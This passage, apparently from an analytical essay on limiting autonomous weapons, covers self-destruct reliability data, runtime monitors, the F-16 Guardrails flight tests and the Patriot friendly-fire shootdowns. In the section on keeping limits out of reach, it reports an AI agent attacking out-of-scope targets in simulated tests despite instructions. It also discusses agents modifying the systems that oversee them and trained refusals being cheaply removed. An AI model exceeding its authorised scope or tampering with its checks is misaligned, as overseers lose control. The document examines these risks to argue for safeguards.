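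If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, and up to 10 may still work after four months. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets the standard, the back-up must disable 99% of the remaining mines. The drafters could set such a strict requirement for the back-up because a battery runs flat by itself, whereas self-destruction requires a chain of parts to work. The same reasoning favours making autonomous weapons hold fire by default, provided that firing requires a permission that expires.

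The one-in-a-thousand figure refers to mines that still function as mines. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, and someone has to remove it. The figures are standards for design and construction. The protocol does not prescribe a test or require anyone to count the mines left on a battlefield. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, it sets no percentages and requires an effective mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

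The protocol leaves a further gap for anti-personnel mines laid by other means. These mines need neither mechanism if they lie inside a guarded fence. If enemy action forces the guards out, the protocol excuses their side from maintaining the fence until it regains control of the area, so mines with no default of their own can also end up unguarded. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon would be to leave out the default because an operator is supervising, and then lose that supervision.

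There is little evidence on how self-destructing mines perform in war. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, described the effect of American self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War as unknown. The Department of Defense objected that a draft of the report contained factual inaccuracies and speculation. The evidence on submunitions is better because clearance teams counted the ones that remained.

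### How the M85 performed in Lebanon

The M85 is a bomblet of about 300 grams that Israel Military Industries designed to replace less reliable American types. An artillery shell releases 49 of them in the air. Each is supposed to explode on impact. If it doesn't, a burning delay should set it off 15 seconds after the fuze arms, which normally means 5 to 7 seconds after it lands. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% would fail. When British forces fired M85s in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%.

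*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared such claims with what Israel's shells left behind in southern Lebanon in 2006. King is a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines. They examined six strike sites in detail and reached firm figures for three.

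To calculate a failure rate, the researchers needed the number of duds and the number of bomblets fired. Clearance teams searched for duds on and below the surface, and the researchers added some that Lebanese soldiers had already removed from known positions. At one site they also counted a dud that had exploded and killed a goat. Israel had not released its firing data, so they worked out the number of shells from empty casings and tail sections on the ground and multiplied it by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell.

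| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, one shell at site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The count was conservative in one respect, because it left out shells that had opened too low or not at all. Those failures are weak evidence of how reliable the bomblet itself is. At the third site, three such shells had left another 43 duds, bringing the total there to 49. Including them would raise that site's rate to 25%, and a family living there would have to deal with all of the duds.

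The choice of sites, however, could inflate the average. Clearance organisations only report places where they find duds, so a shell whose bomblets had all exploded would never have entered the sample. This is unlikely to account for a tenfold gap. If bomblets failed independently at a rate of 1%, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Bomblets from the same shell share the same spin and probably don't fail independently, so the true odds would be less extreme. Still, at a 1% failure rate, the shells in the three Lebanese rows would have left about 4 duds in total, and they left at least 42.

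The Norwegian test shows why the claims were so far off. The bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always works, so the self-destruct mechanism rarely had to operate. Of the 9,408 bomblets, only 35 armed and then failed to explode on impact. The mechanism destroyed 26 of them, or 74%. Without it, the test would have produced 130 duds instead of 104, a failure rate of 1.4% instead of 1.1%.

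The other 95 duds never armed, and the self-destruct mechanism cannot work until the bomblet has armed. It also shares its detonator with the impact fuze, so a bad detonator disables both. In Lebanon, about half the duds from normally opened shells had armed fully, which means that both ways of exploding had failed. The M85's self-destruct mechanism therefore depended on many of the same parts as the impact fuze it was supposed to back up. A drone would have the same weakness if its default action ran on the computer that had crashed.

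Some of the lower dud rates claimed for the M85, such as a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, count only armed duds. Norwegian People's Aid gives a hypothetical test in which 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the "dangerous dud rate" is 0.7%. The Norwegian test of 2006, with 9 armed duds, would have a dangerous dud rate of about 0.1%. King and colleagues reject the distinction because sensitivity tests showed that rough handling can arm an unarmed bomblet and then set it off. Armed M85s are also harder to clear than older types because disposal teams cannot push the arming slide back into its safe position.

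The M85 left fewer duds than the older American bomblets Israel fired in the same war, which had no self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the mechanism and how much from better manufacturing and newer stock. Self-destruction may have helped, but far less than governments had assumed.

The argument has recently resumed. Lithuania has left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) reissued the M85 study to counter claims that newer safety mechanisms have solved the problem. The organisation says no new design alters the study's main conclusions. But it campaigns against these weapons, and the notice gives no test results for newer designs, so this claim is weaker evidence than the data from Lebanon.

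The notice also points out that a submunition's small size forces trade-offs between effectiveness and reliability. A loitering munition is larger and has room for a back-up with its own power supply and detonator. It also doesn't have to survive the spin of an artillery shell, which damaged many of the M85s. Its self-destruct mechanism could well work more than 74% of the time, and a default of holding fire should be more reliable still, because nothing has to explode.

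To measure how often a default fails, engineers would have to trigger it repeatedly on purpose, by cutting the link or disabling the main computer. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials with no failures. The Norwegian range fired 9,408 bomblets and tested the self-destruct mechanism 35 times. Even if the mechanism had worked every time, 35 trials could only have shown, with the same confidence, that its failure rate was below about 8%.

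## How a limit is enforced on board

A commander can state an area limit by drawing a square on a map. The limit restrains the weapon only if something on board detects when the next action would break it and stops that action in time.

The obvious place to build in the limits is the software that flies the weapon and selects its targets, which is usually the most complicated software on board and the hardest to check. Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire told a 2014 ICRC expert meeting that all the safety-critical software then flying on aircraft was predictable, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. He said that many of the better methods for recognising objects and planning routes lacked this property, and that regulators had no way to certify them for flight control or weapons release.

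Engineers can enforce a limit with a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the main system's actions and overrides those that would break the limit. The main system can then be as complicated as its designers like, because they have to show only that the monitor works and that the main system cannot bypass it.

### From proposed action to override

Suppose a drone has permission to search one square of farmland. Many times a second, the drone goes through these steps:

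1. The main system proposes an action, such as turning east to follow a vehicle. The command goes to the monitor and not straight to the controls.
2. The monitor uses a simple model of flight to predict where the action would take the drone.
3. The monitor then predicts whether, from that point, a backup controller could still keep the drone inside the square by flying one fixed manoeuvre, such as a level turn away from the edge.
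4. If it could, the monitor passes the command on. If it could not, the backup controller takes over immediately.

The third step is needed because a drone can be inside its limits and already certain to break them. A drone flying at 50 metres a second towards an edge 20 metres away will reach it in 0.4 seconds, which is too little time for any manoeuvre. The monitor has to intervene at the last moment when the backup still works, which comes well before the drone reaches the edge.

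Military jets already use this principle to avoid hitting the ground, which *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the leading cause of death in F-16s. An automatic system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and intervenes only if it predicts a crash, rolling the wings level and pulling up. This backup manoeuvre is crude, but it only has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

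On a weapon, the monitor must also control the firing circuit. Before each engagement, it checks that the predicted point of impact lies inside the area, that time remains and that the weapon has shots left. If any check fails, the monitor leaves the circuit open so the weapon cannot fire. What a flying weapon does next depends on its fail-safe default.

### The condition at a boundary

For some limits, engineers can prove that a monitor will keep the vehicle inside. The proof uses a function h(x), a number that the monitor calculates from the vehicle's state x (its position, speed and heading). Engineers choose h so that it is positive inside the permitted region, zero on the edge and negative outside. The monitor then allows only actions that satisfy

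dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ (gamma) is a positive constant. Deep inside the region h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge itself, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts inside and always satisfies the condition therefore stays inside. More exactly, h after t seconds is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

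The simplest choice for h is the distance to the boundary. The condition then limits the drone's speed toward the boundary to γ times the remaining distance. If γ is 0.1 per second, the drone may approach at no more than 50 metres a second when 500 metres remain, and no more than 10 metres a second when 100 metres remain. A drone that always approaches at the maximum speed halves its distance about every seven seconds. If it starts 500 metres away, after half a minute it is about 25 metres from the boundary and approaching at 2.5 metres a second.

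The choice of γ depends on how hard the drone can brake. With γ at 0.1, a drone arriving at 50 metres a second has to start slowing down 500 metres out, at 5 metres per second squared. With γ at 0.2, it can keep its full speed until 250 metres out, but then has to brake twice as hard, at 10 metres per second squared. If the motors cannot brake that hard, the drone will break the condition and the proof will no longer apply.

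Time limits need a different method. If h is the time remaining, no controller can slow its fall, so the monitor can only block the firing circuit when time runs out. It must also block attacks that would start before the limit but end after it. If a dive takes 12 seconds, the last permitted dive starts 12 seconds before the limit. A limit on the number of engagements needs only a counter, but the count must survive a computer restart so that a crash doesn't reset the weapon's allowance.

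### Aircraft that cannot stop

A drone with rotors can slow down and hover at the boundary. A fixed-wing aircraft needs air moving over its wings, so it has to turn instead. In a level turn its radius is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is its speed, φ (phi) is the angle at which it banks and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 50 metres a second and 45 degrees of bank, the radius is about 255 metres. An aircraft heading straight at the boundary will get 255 metres closer before it is flying parallel to it, and it also covers some ground while rolling into the bank. Doubling the speed makes the radius four times as large, a little over a kilometre.

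The plain distance rule works poorly for such an aircraft. Suppose it flies straight at the boundary at 50 metres a second and begins to turn 500 metres away, where the rule starts to restrict it. A second later it is about 450 metres away, so the rule allows a closing speed of 45 metres a second. But its heading has changed by only 11 degrees, and it is still closing at 49 metres a second. It has broken the rule, although it will miss the boundary by about 245 metres. To satisfy the rule throughout the turn, it would have to begin turning about 560 metres away, even if it could bank instantly. A better h for an aircraft accounts for its ability to turn, as the one used in the F-16 tests described below does.

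### The boundary that the drone actually keeps

The monitor calculates h from the position that the navigation system reports. If that position can be wrong by up to 50 metres, a drone that never crosses the line on its own map may actually be up to 50 metres outside it.

Engineers can correct for this by subtracting the largest possible error from h. With 500 metres left on the map, h becomes 450 metres and the maximum speed toward the boundary drops to 45 metres a second. The drone can no longer use a 50-metre strip along the inside edge of its permitted area, but it stays within the real boundary.

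Keeping a margin inside the boundary works only if someone knows how large the drone's position error can be. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone may have to work out its position from its own turns and accelerations, and the error grows as it flies. Suppose the error can grow by a kilometre an hour, and the permitted area is a square two kilometres on each side. After 15 minutes, the margin is 250 metres and the usable area has shrunk from 4 square kilometres to 2.25. After half an hour, 1 square kilometre is left. After an hour, none is left, so the drone should have switched to its default action before then.

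False satellite signals are more dangerous because the reported position can be wrong by kilometres while the receiver appears to work normally. The monitor would then keep the drone inside the wrong square. With a second source of position, such as a camera that compares the ground with a stored map, the monitor may be able to detect that the two positions disagree, provided the sources do not share a fault.

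### The F-16 tests

The best public evidence that such a monitor can enforce several limits at once comes from a September 2024 test on a piloted fighter jet. Singletary and colleagues ran a system called Guardrails on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing advanced flight-control software, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The same method had earlier stopped a small quadcopter flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it reached a virtual wall.

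Guardrails checks a predicted path rather than imposing the condition on dh/dt directly. The software calculates where its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would take the aircraft from its present state, and finds the lowest value of h along that path. If this value is positive and the path ends with the turn complete, the aircraft can still get back safely. Each limit has its own function, and the software combines them by taking the smallest value.

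Older monitors often switch abruptly, taking all control from the pilot when they intervene. Guardrails mixes the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

As long as h is positive, λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β (beta) sets how early the backup begins to affect the command. The backup supplies 5% of the command when β times h is 3, and 37% when it is 1. At least for the aircraft described by the equations, the mixture cannot carry it across the limit, because the backup flies alone at the edge and the calculation has already shown that its turn stays inside.

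The programme had 14 test points over five flights. The tests began with single limits. One restricted the load factor, the force that presses the pilot into the seat, to between 0.2 and 4 times normal gravity (g). Another kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a third kept it on one side of a geofence, a line on the map. The final tests combined the geofence, altitude and g limits.

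The pilot's job was to break the limits. In one of the combined tests, he dived toward the altitude floor while heading for the geofence, tried to bank into the geofence, flew away, and then turned hard back toward it with the nose down. When he pulled up sharply at the floor, Guardrails allowed the climb but held the command to 4 g. In another test, he was told to violate the limits several times during a ten-minute run. Sometimes the software had to roll the aircraft in the opposite direction to his command.

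The aircraft did not cross the geofence or drop below the floor, but the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had limited the command sent to the aircraft rather than the force itself, using a simplified model of how the controls respond. The real controls responded in a more complicated way and overshot. A slightly tighter limit on the command would have kept the load factor within its limits. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control passed back and forth.

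Singletary and colleagues report success on every test point, so they evidently regard the overshoots as minor. They are minor for a pilot's comfort, but a weapon needs an extra margin because the mathematical guarantee covers a model, not the real vehicle. Their model treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind, for example. In the drone example above, a 10-metre-a-second wind blowing toward the boundary would carry the turning aircraft about 85 metres further than the formula predicts.

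Fourteen test points is also a small sample. If they were independent trials, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, with 95% confidence. That figure understates the strength of the evidence, because the pilot was trying to get past the limits and the physics of the aircraft is well understood. But he could also switch Guardrails off, and one test ended when he took over. A weapon out of contact has nobody on board to do that. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety software.

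### Why the proof does not cover what is outside

Suppose the limit is "attack only tanks". An engineer can write down a function that is positive when the target is a tank and negative when it is a bus, but the drone has no instrument to measure it, only a camera and a program that scores how much the picture resembles a tank.

The boundary proof relied on three conditions that do not hold here. Position errors have a size in metres, so a margin can absorb them, but no such margin can cover the mistake of taking a bus for a tank. Distance to a boundary also shrinks gradually, which gives the monitor time to act. A family can step out of a doorway beside the target in a second, and earlier readings may give no warning. Finally, the proof assumed that the drone can always turn away from a boundary, and no manoeuvre can similarly correct a misidentification.

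The monitor can enforce a rule about the score, such as "fire only above 0.95". Even if it enforces this rule perfectly, the weapon may still attack mostly civilians. Suppose an area contains 2 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and 90% of the tanks and 1% of the civilian vehicles score above 0.95. On average, the monitor will permit attacks on 1.8 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles, so more than half of the permitted targets will be civilian.

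The best-known attempt to extend the idea to the laws of war is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The component checks each proposed use of force against coded rules and blocks any that they forbid. Its name recalls the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, but Arkin's would have to respond to things that are harder to detect than the speed of a shaft, such as whether a man with his arms half raised is surrendering.

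Arkin argued for this kind of restraint at the ICRC's 2014 meeting. He said that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge, which a machine need not have. A machine also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. He thought robots could avoid the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which he believed had contributed to the Vincennes disaster. His standard was that machines do better than soldiers, not that they be perfect, and he expected them to meet it first in narrow, well-defined situations, "not soon and not easily".

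His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he called the research "baby-steps". Telling targets from non-targets and recognising people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered were still unsolved problems. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology could meet international standards.

Ansell's account of how machines form beliefs shows why those two problems matter. A program may report a blue car with 90% certainty. The machine combines many such reports into a judgement about what is happening, so that judgement is uncertain too. If an attack is lawful only when four separate judgements are all correct, and each independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all four are correct is about 66%. Coding the rules more carefully doesn't improve this figure. Measurements of the machine itself can also mislead.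 In Ansell's example, an inaccurate gauge leads a machine to conclude wrongly that it has a fuel leak. Engineers can test a fuel gauge against a known quantity of fuel, but they have no equivalent test for everything a camera may see in a war.

Some of the inputs would not come from sensors. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, told the meeting that the hardest part of proportionality for a machine would be assessing an attack's military advantage, not the risk to civilians. The value of destroying a bridge changes with the commander's plans and with what both sides are doing. Unless an attack is expected to cause no civilian harm or clearly negligible harm, he argued, the machine would need constant updates, and a weapon without a communications link cannot receive them. Sassòli was otherwise fairly open to autonomous weapons and thought they might one day respect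 the law better than soldiers, which gives his objection more weight.

A governor does not offer the kind of assurance that a geofence does, but it could still be worth having as an extra check, as long as commanders don't relax other limits because of it.

### Keeping the limits out of the system's reach

Even a perfect monitor cannot reliably enforce a limit if the main system can change the numbers the monitor checks. If a planning program that searches for ways to reach more targets has access to the stored boundary, it may enlarge the boundary simply because doing so gives a better score. A software fault could also overwrite the boundary.

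Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which looks at AI agents that write code inside the companies developing them. They consider the risk of losing control especially high when the AI can modify the company's code and infrastructure, and possibly the systems used to train and evaluate it. Their analysis is exploratory and draws on public documents about a generic company, so it identifies ways safeguards might fail but does not measure how often they do. Their reasoning still applies quite directly to a weapon.

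The main computer should be able to read the limits, so that it can plan within them, but not change them. The monitor should have its own processor, its own power supply and preferably its own source of position. If it takes its position from the main computer, an error there can let the weapon fire outside the limit even though the stored boundary is unchanged. The M85's self-destruct mechanism had a similar weakness, because it shared a detonator with the impact fuze and failed when that detonator was bad. The only route to the firing circuit should run through the monitor, which must enable each firing, so that the weapon cannot fire if the monitor breaks down.

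Carlucci and colleagues point out that an otherwise valid control becomes ineffective if monitoring or intervention comes too late, and they question whether checks that can lag by 30 minutes are adequate for agents that act quickly. A drone flying at 50 metres a second can travel 100 metres past its boundary during a two-second monitoring delay.

Each mission is different, so people need a way to change the limits. A sensible arrangement is for an authorised person to load them before launch, and for the system to accept only tighter limits afterwards, such as a smaller area or an earlier end. An enemy who forged a change could then make the weapon useless but could not send it into a town. Carlucci and colleagues found almost the reverse on one point in the published rules of AI companies, which named an authority that could expand a model's deployment but none with the matching power to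 contract it.

They also warn that safeguards can lose their independence gradually. Reviewers may approve each small change on its merits without anyone checking the combined effect. For example, after a sensor on a weapon fails, a maintenance crew might temporarily let the monitor use the main computer's position data, and a later software update might make that permanent. Someone has to retest the whole arrangement after changes, including by trying to make the main system get past the safeguards.

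Developers can also try to train a limit into the model that controls the weapon, but enforcement then depends on the component that the monitor is meant to check. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers trained limits for another purpose, reassuring rival countries that American AI would not threaten their survival. It notes that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also cheaply undo a trained habit of refusing. The paper discusses building restrictions into the hardware that runs the model instead, but the technology may need several more years. A geofence monitor is much simpler, since it only has to compare positions and not judge what an AI is capable of.

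The weakest form of limit is an instruction to the AI, because the agent that is supposed to obey it also interprets it. A monitor that controls the only route to the firing circuit blocks a forbidden shot whatever the main system has concluded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action in simulated cyber tests more often than the company's earlier models. It completed attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off safeguards that are meant to block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Still, it occasionally went out of scope even after AISI had stated the permitted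 scope more explicitly, and it sometimes took an automated reply as approval. OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's result, though the two organisations ran different tests. AISI tested software agents, not weapons, so the percentages don't measure how often a drone would ignore its orders. A separate monitor can fail too, and AISI cautions that isolation and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. A drone's monitor is easier to protect if the main computer has no connection through which to change it.

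## What limits cannot guarantee in situations nobody foresaw

Limits can restrict where, when and how often a weapon uses force, but they cannot ensure that each use within those limits is right. Even if a monitor works perfectly and keeps every shot inside the permitted square, before the deadline and within the permitted number, the weapon could still hit a bus that is in the square at the time.

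The commander is supposed to judge the attack before launching the weapon. The ICRC asks commanders to account for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike. That assessment does not cover a situation nobody could reasonably foresee, but such a situation may well fall within the weapon's limits. The weapon can then attack within its limits even though nobody has judged the attack in those circumstances.

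Limits on a system's own state, such as its location, hold up well in unforeseen situations. A drone with reliable navigation stays inside its assigned square during a flood or a snowstorm, even if whoever drew the square considered neither. Limits that depend on recognizing things in the outside world are more fragile, because recognition tends to be worst when the surroundings differ most from those engineers prepared for.

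### Four kinds of novelty

Sensor readings may be unlike anything the engineers used to train or test the recogniser. For example, a thermal camera may view a van with scrap metal on its roof through smoke. A person standing beside the van would know it was an ordinary vehicle, but the software has only the readings, which may resemble those of an armoured vehicle.

The scene can also change after launch. The weapon may then recognise everything correctly even though the commander's information is out of date. For example, villagers may take shelter beside a tank that stood alone in a field when the drone took off, a ceasefire may begin while the drone is out of contact, or a soldier may surrender.

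In other cases, the rules do not mention what is happening. Suppose a river floods and an enemy tank crew stops to tow a bus full of passengers out of the water. The drone correctly identifies a tank, inside the permitted area and before the deadline. The instruction to attack tanks clearly applies, although nobody who wrote it considered a tank rescuing civilians. Engineers could add a rule about towing afterwards, but the next unforeseen case will probably involve something else.

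Finally, the weapon may meet other systems, or an enemy trying to fool it. Suppose a munition that hunts radars flies near a neutral warship. The ship's defences detect it and switch on a tracking radar, which the munition attacks. Both machines have done what their designers intended. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a method from safety engineering to systems that contain AI. They warn that such systems can create risk even when every component behaves as intended, so testing the components one at a time may not reveal the danger.

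A deceptive enemy is more dangerous than random error because he looks for inputs that the weapon handles badly. He can heat a decoy so that it resembles a tank, or disguise a tank as a bus. A weapon's average error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform when someone deliberately picks the hardest cases. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of unintended engagements.

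### What a clean test record supports

Engineers can estimate the misidentification rate, q, by showing the recogniser many civilian vehicles and counting how often it takes one for a target. Suppose it makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If the true rate is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

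(1 − q)^n = 0.05

When q is small, the left side is close to e^(−qn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the upper bound on q is about

3/n

So 600 trials without a mistake support the claim that q is at most 0.005, the figure in the earlier vehicle example. One mistake in the 600 would raise that bound to about 0.008, and the testers would then need about 950 trials in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 0.005.

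The trials have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If the 600 trials consist of 30 pictures of each of 20 models of van, and the recogniser gets each model either always right or always wrong, the testers have in effect run only 20 trials. If the recogniser makes no errors, they can conclude only that it gets no more than about 14% of models wrong.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 60 of the 600 trials took place in snow and none in thick smoke. The upper bound for snow alone is 3/60, or 0.05, which is ten times the overall bound of 0.005, and the test gives no bound for thick smoke. A commander who is told only that "q is at most 0.005" would not know this.

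More testing helps with foreseeable conditions. An army that expects to fight in snow can run 600 trials in snow. It cannot run trials for a condition nobody has thought of, and it cannot sample at random from everything that might happen in a war.

### The same mission in unfamiliar conditions

Take the tightly limited mission again, in which the weapon examines 22.5 civilian vehicles on average and has about an 11% chance of at least one wrongful engagement. Now suppose that smoke drifts across the area and q rises to 0.05, which the tests had not ruled out. The chance becomes

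1 − (1 − 0.05)^22.5 ≈ 68%

The weapon has stayed in its area, stopped on time and broken no limit.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles examined | Chance of an error, q = 0.005 | Chance of an error, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km², 15 minutes | 22.5 | 11% | 68% |
| 5 km², 1 hour | 30 | 14% | 79% |
| 10 km², 15 minutes | 45 | 20% | 90% |
| 10 km², 1 hour | 60 | 26% | 95% |

The limits still reduce harm in smoke, where the tight mission would produce about 1.1 wrongful engagements on average and the loosest mission 3. A cap of one engagement would limit either mission to one wrongly engaged vehicle. But the commander chose the tight limits to get the risk down to 11%, and that figure depended on more than the limits.

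If he knew about the smoke, he could cancel the launch or shrink the area drastically, so that the drone examined only about two civilian vehicles and the risk stayed at the original 11% despite the higher error rate. He can't do either if the smoke arrives after the drone has lost contact.

The risk can rise even if conditions change for only some vehicles. If one vehicle in ten is unfamiliar enough to raise q to 0.05, the average rate is 0.0095 and the risk for the tight mission is about 19%, nearly double what it would be if every vehicle were familiar. The weapon may have made no errors with the other vehicles.

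### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of pre-set criteria in war occurred during the invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three people.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the pilot had just begun his descent. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew challenged it electronically with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

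The computer applied its criteria correctly, but they were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria, called the target profile in this report, should have been "much tauter" and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq.

Several other things had to go wrong as well. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. Because the crew did not know it had failed, they had no reason to use the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, though loading them might not have helped if the Tornado's equipment had no power.

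The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link with headquarters, but people still decided to fire. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

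It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry puts it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two figures may measure different stretches of the engagement. A minute might be enough to question a symbol on a screen, but ten seconds probably isn't. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

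*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that an American investigation found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. This finding is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on limits, because the crew killed two allies even though the computer's criteria were met and they had obeyed their rules.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to US Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also designated it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. The three identifications seemed separate but were not independent, because each report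 increased confidence in the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account, in which there was no missile, only a false track created by electromagnetic interference between radars. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired, but they had left the system in automatic mode. An officer at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

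The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command's summary is the official version, but it does not explain how the radar picture misled the operators. Hawley, who had worked on Patriot for decades, offers an explanation, though he was writing fourteen years later and giving his own views. If he is right, the safeguard that commanders improvised after the first accident helped cause the second, because it interacted with an automatic mode in a way the officer did not know about or had forgotten.

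### What the inquiries recommended

The British board made 12 recommendations, including more research into how Tornado IFF equipment fails and closer coordination between those who plan the use of airspace and those who operate in it. The RAF commander who reviewed its work added an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures are sensible, but they mostly close the particular gaps that led to the accident and do little to protect against failures nobody has foreseen.

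The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, went further. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war that took place. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions. It also asked for better identification of friend or foe (IFF), a shared picture of the airspace and additional protections such as safe return corridors for aircraft. A corridor is in effect an area limit, so the board wanted tighter limits as well as more human control.

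American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, an error rate of 18% per engagement but only about one in 20,500 per coalition flight. To show beforehand that the rate per flight was no higher than this, testers would need more than 60,000 independent trials without a mistaken shootdown. Even if they showed this, a system with that rate would still shoot down two friendly aircraft, on average, in 41,000 flights.

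### How far the Patriot cases support the argument

People were at the controls in both accidents, so neither directly shows what a weapon out of contact would do. But both show that pre-set criteria can match the wrong object even when the software works as designed. The inquiry explicitly found this in the Tornado case. The F/A-18 case is weaker evidence because the sources disagree about where the track came from.

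They are weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen the problem. According to Hawley, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but crew training did not cover this. Developers assumed operators would compensate and never tested whether they did. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning the air defence community about relying on automation, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him it had predicted everything that happened.

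When people say nobody foresaw an accident, often somebody did, but the warning never reached the people who set the limits. Better testing and better use of old test reports could prevent some of these accidents. But a general warning that a system misclassifies things would not have let anyone predict a silent transponder, a particular descent and a communications van still in transit, all on the same night.

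The crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley argues that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is effectively fully automated. If this is right, the Tornado incident is partial evidence about unsupervised weapons, because the human check added little, and putting a person back in the loop would not by itself have solved the problem.

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles, so there were no more friendly-fire launches. No more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned how the restriction would have affected the defence against them. In tests of a software upgrade in 2006, soldiers still produced similar friendly-fire incidents, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that these kept occurring in tests, particularly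 when events did not follow the script.

### Could the weapon notice that something is unfamiliar?

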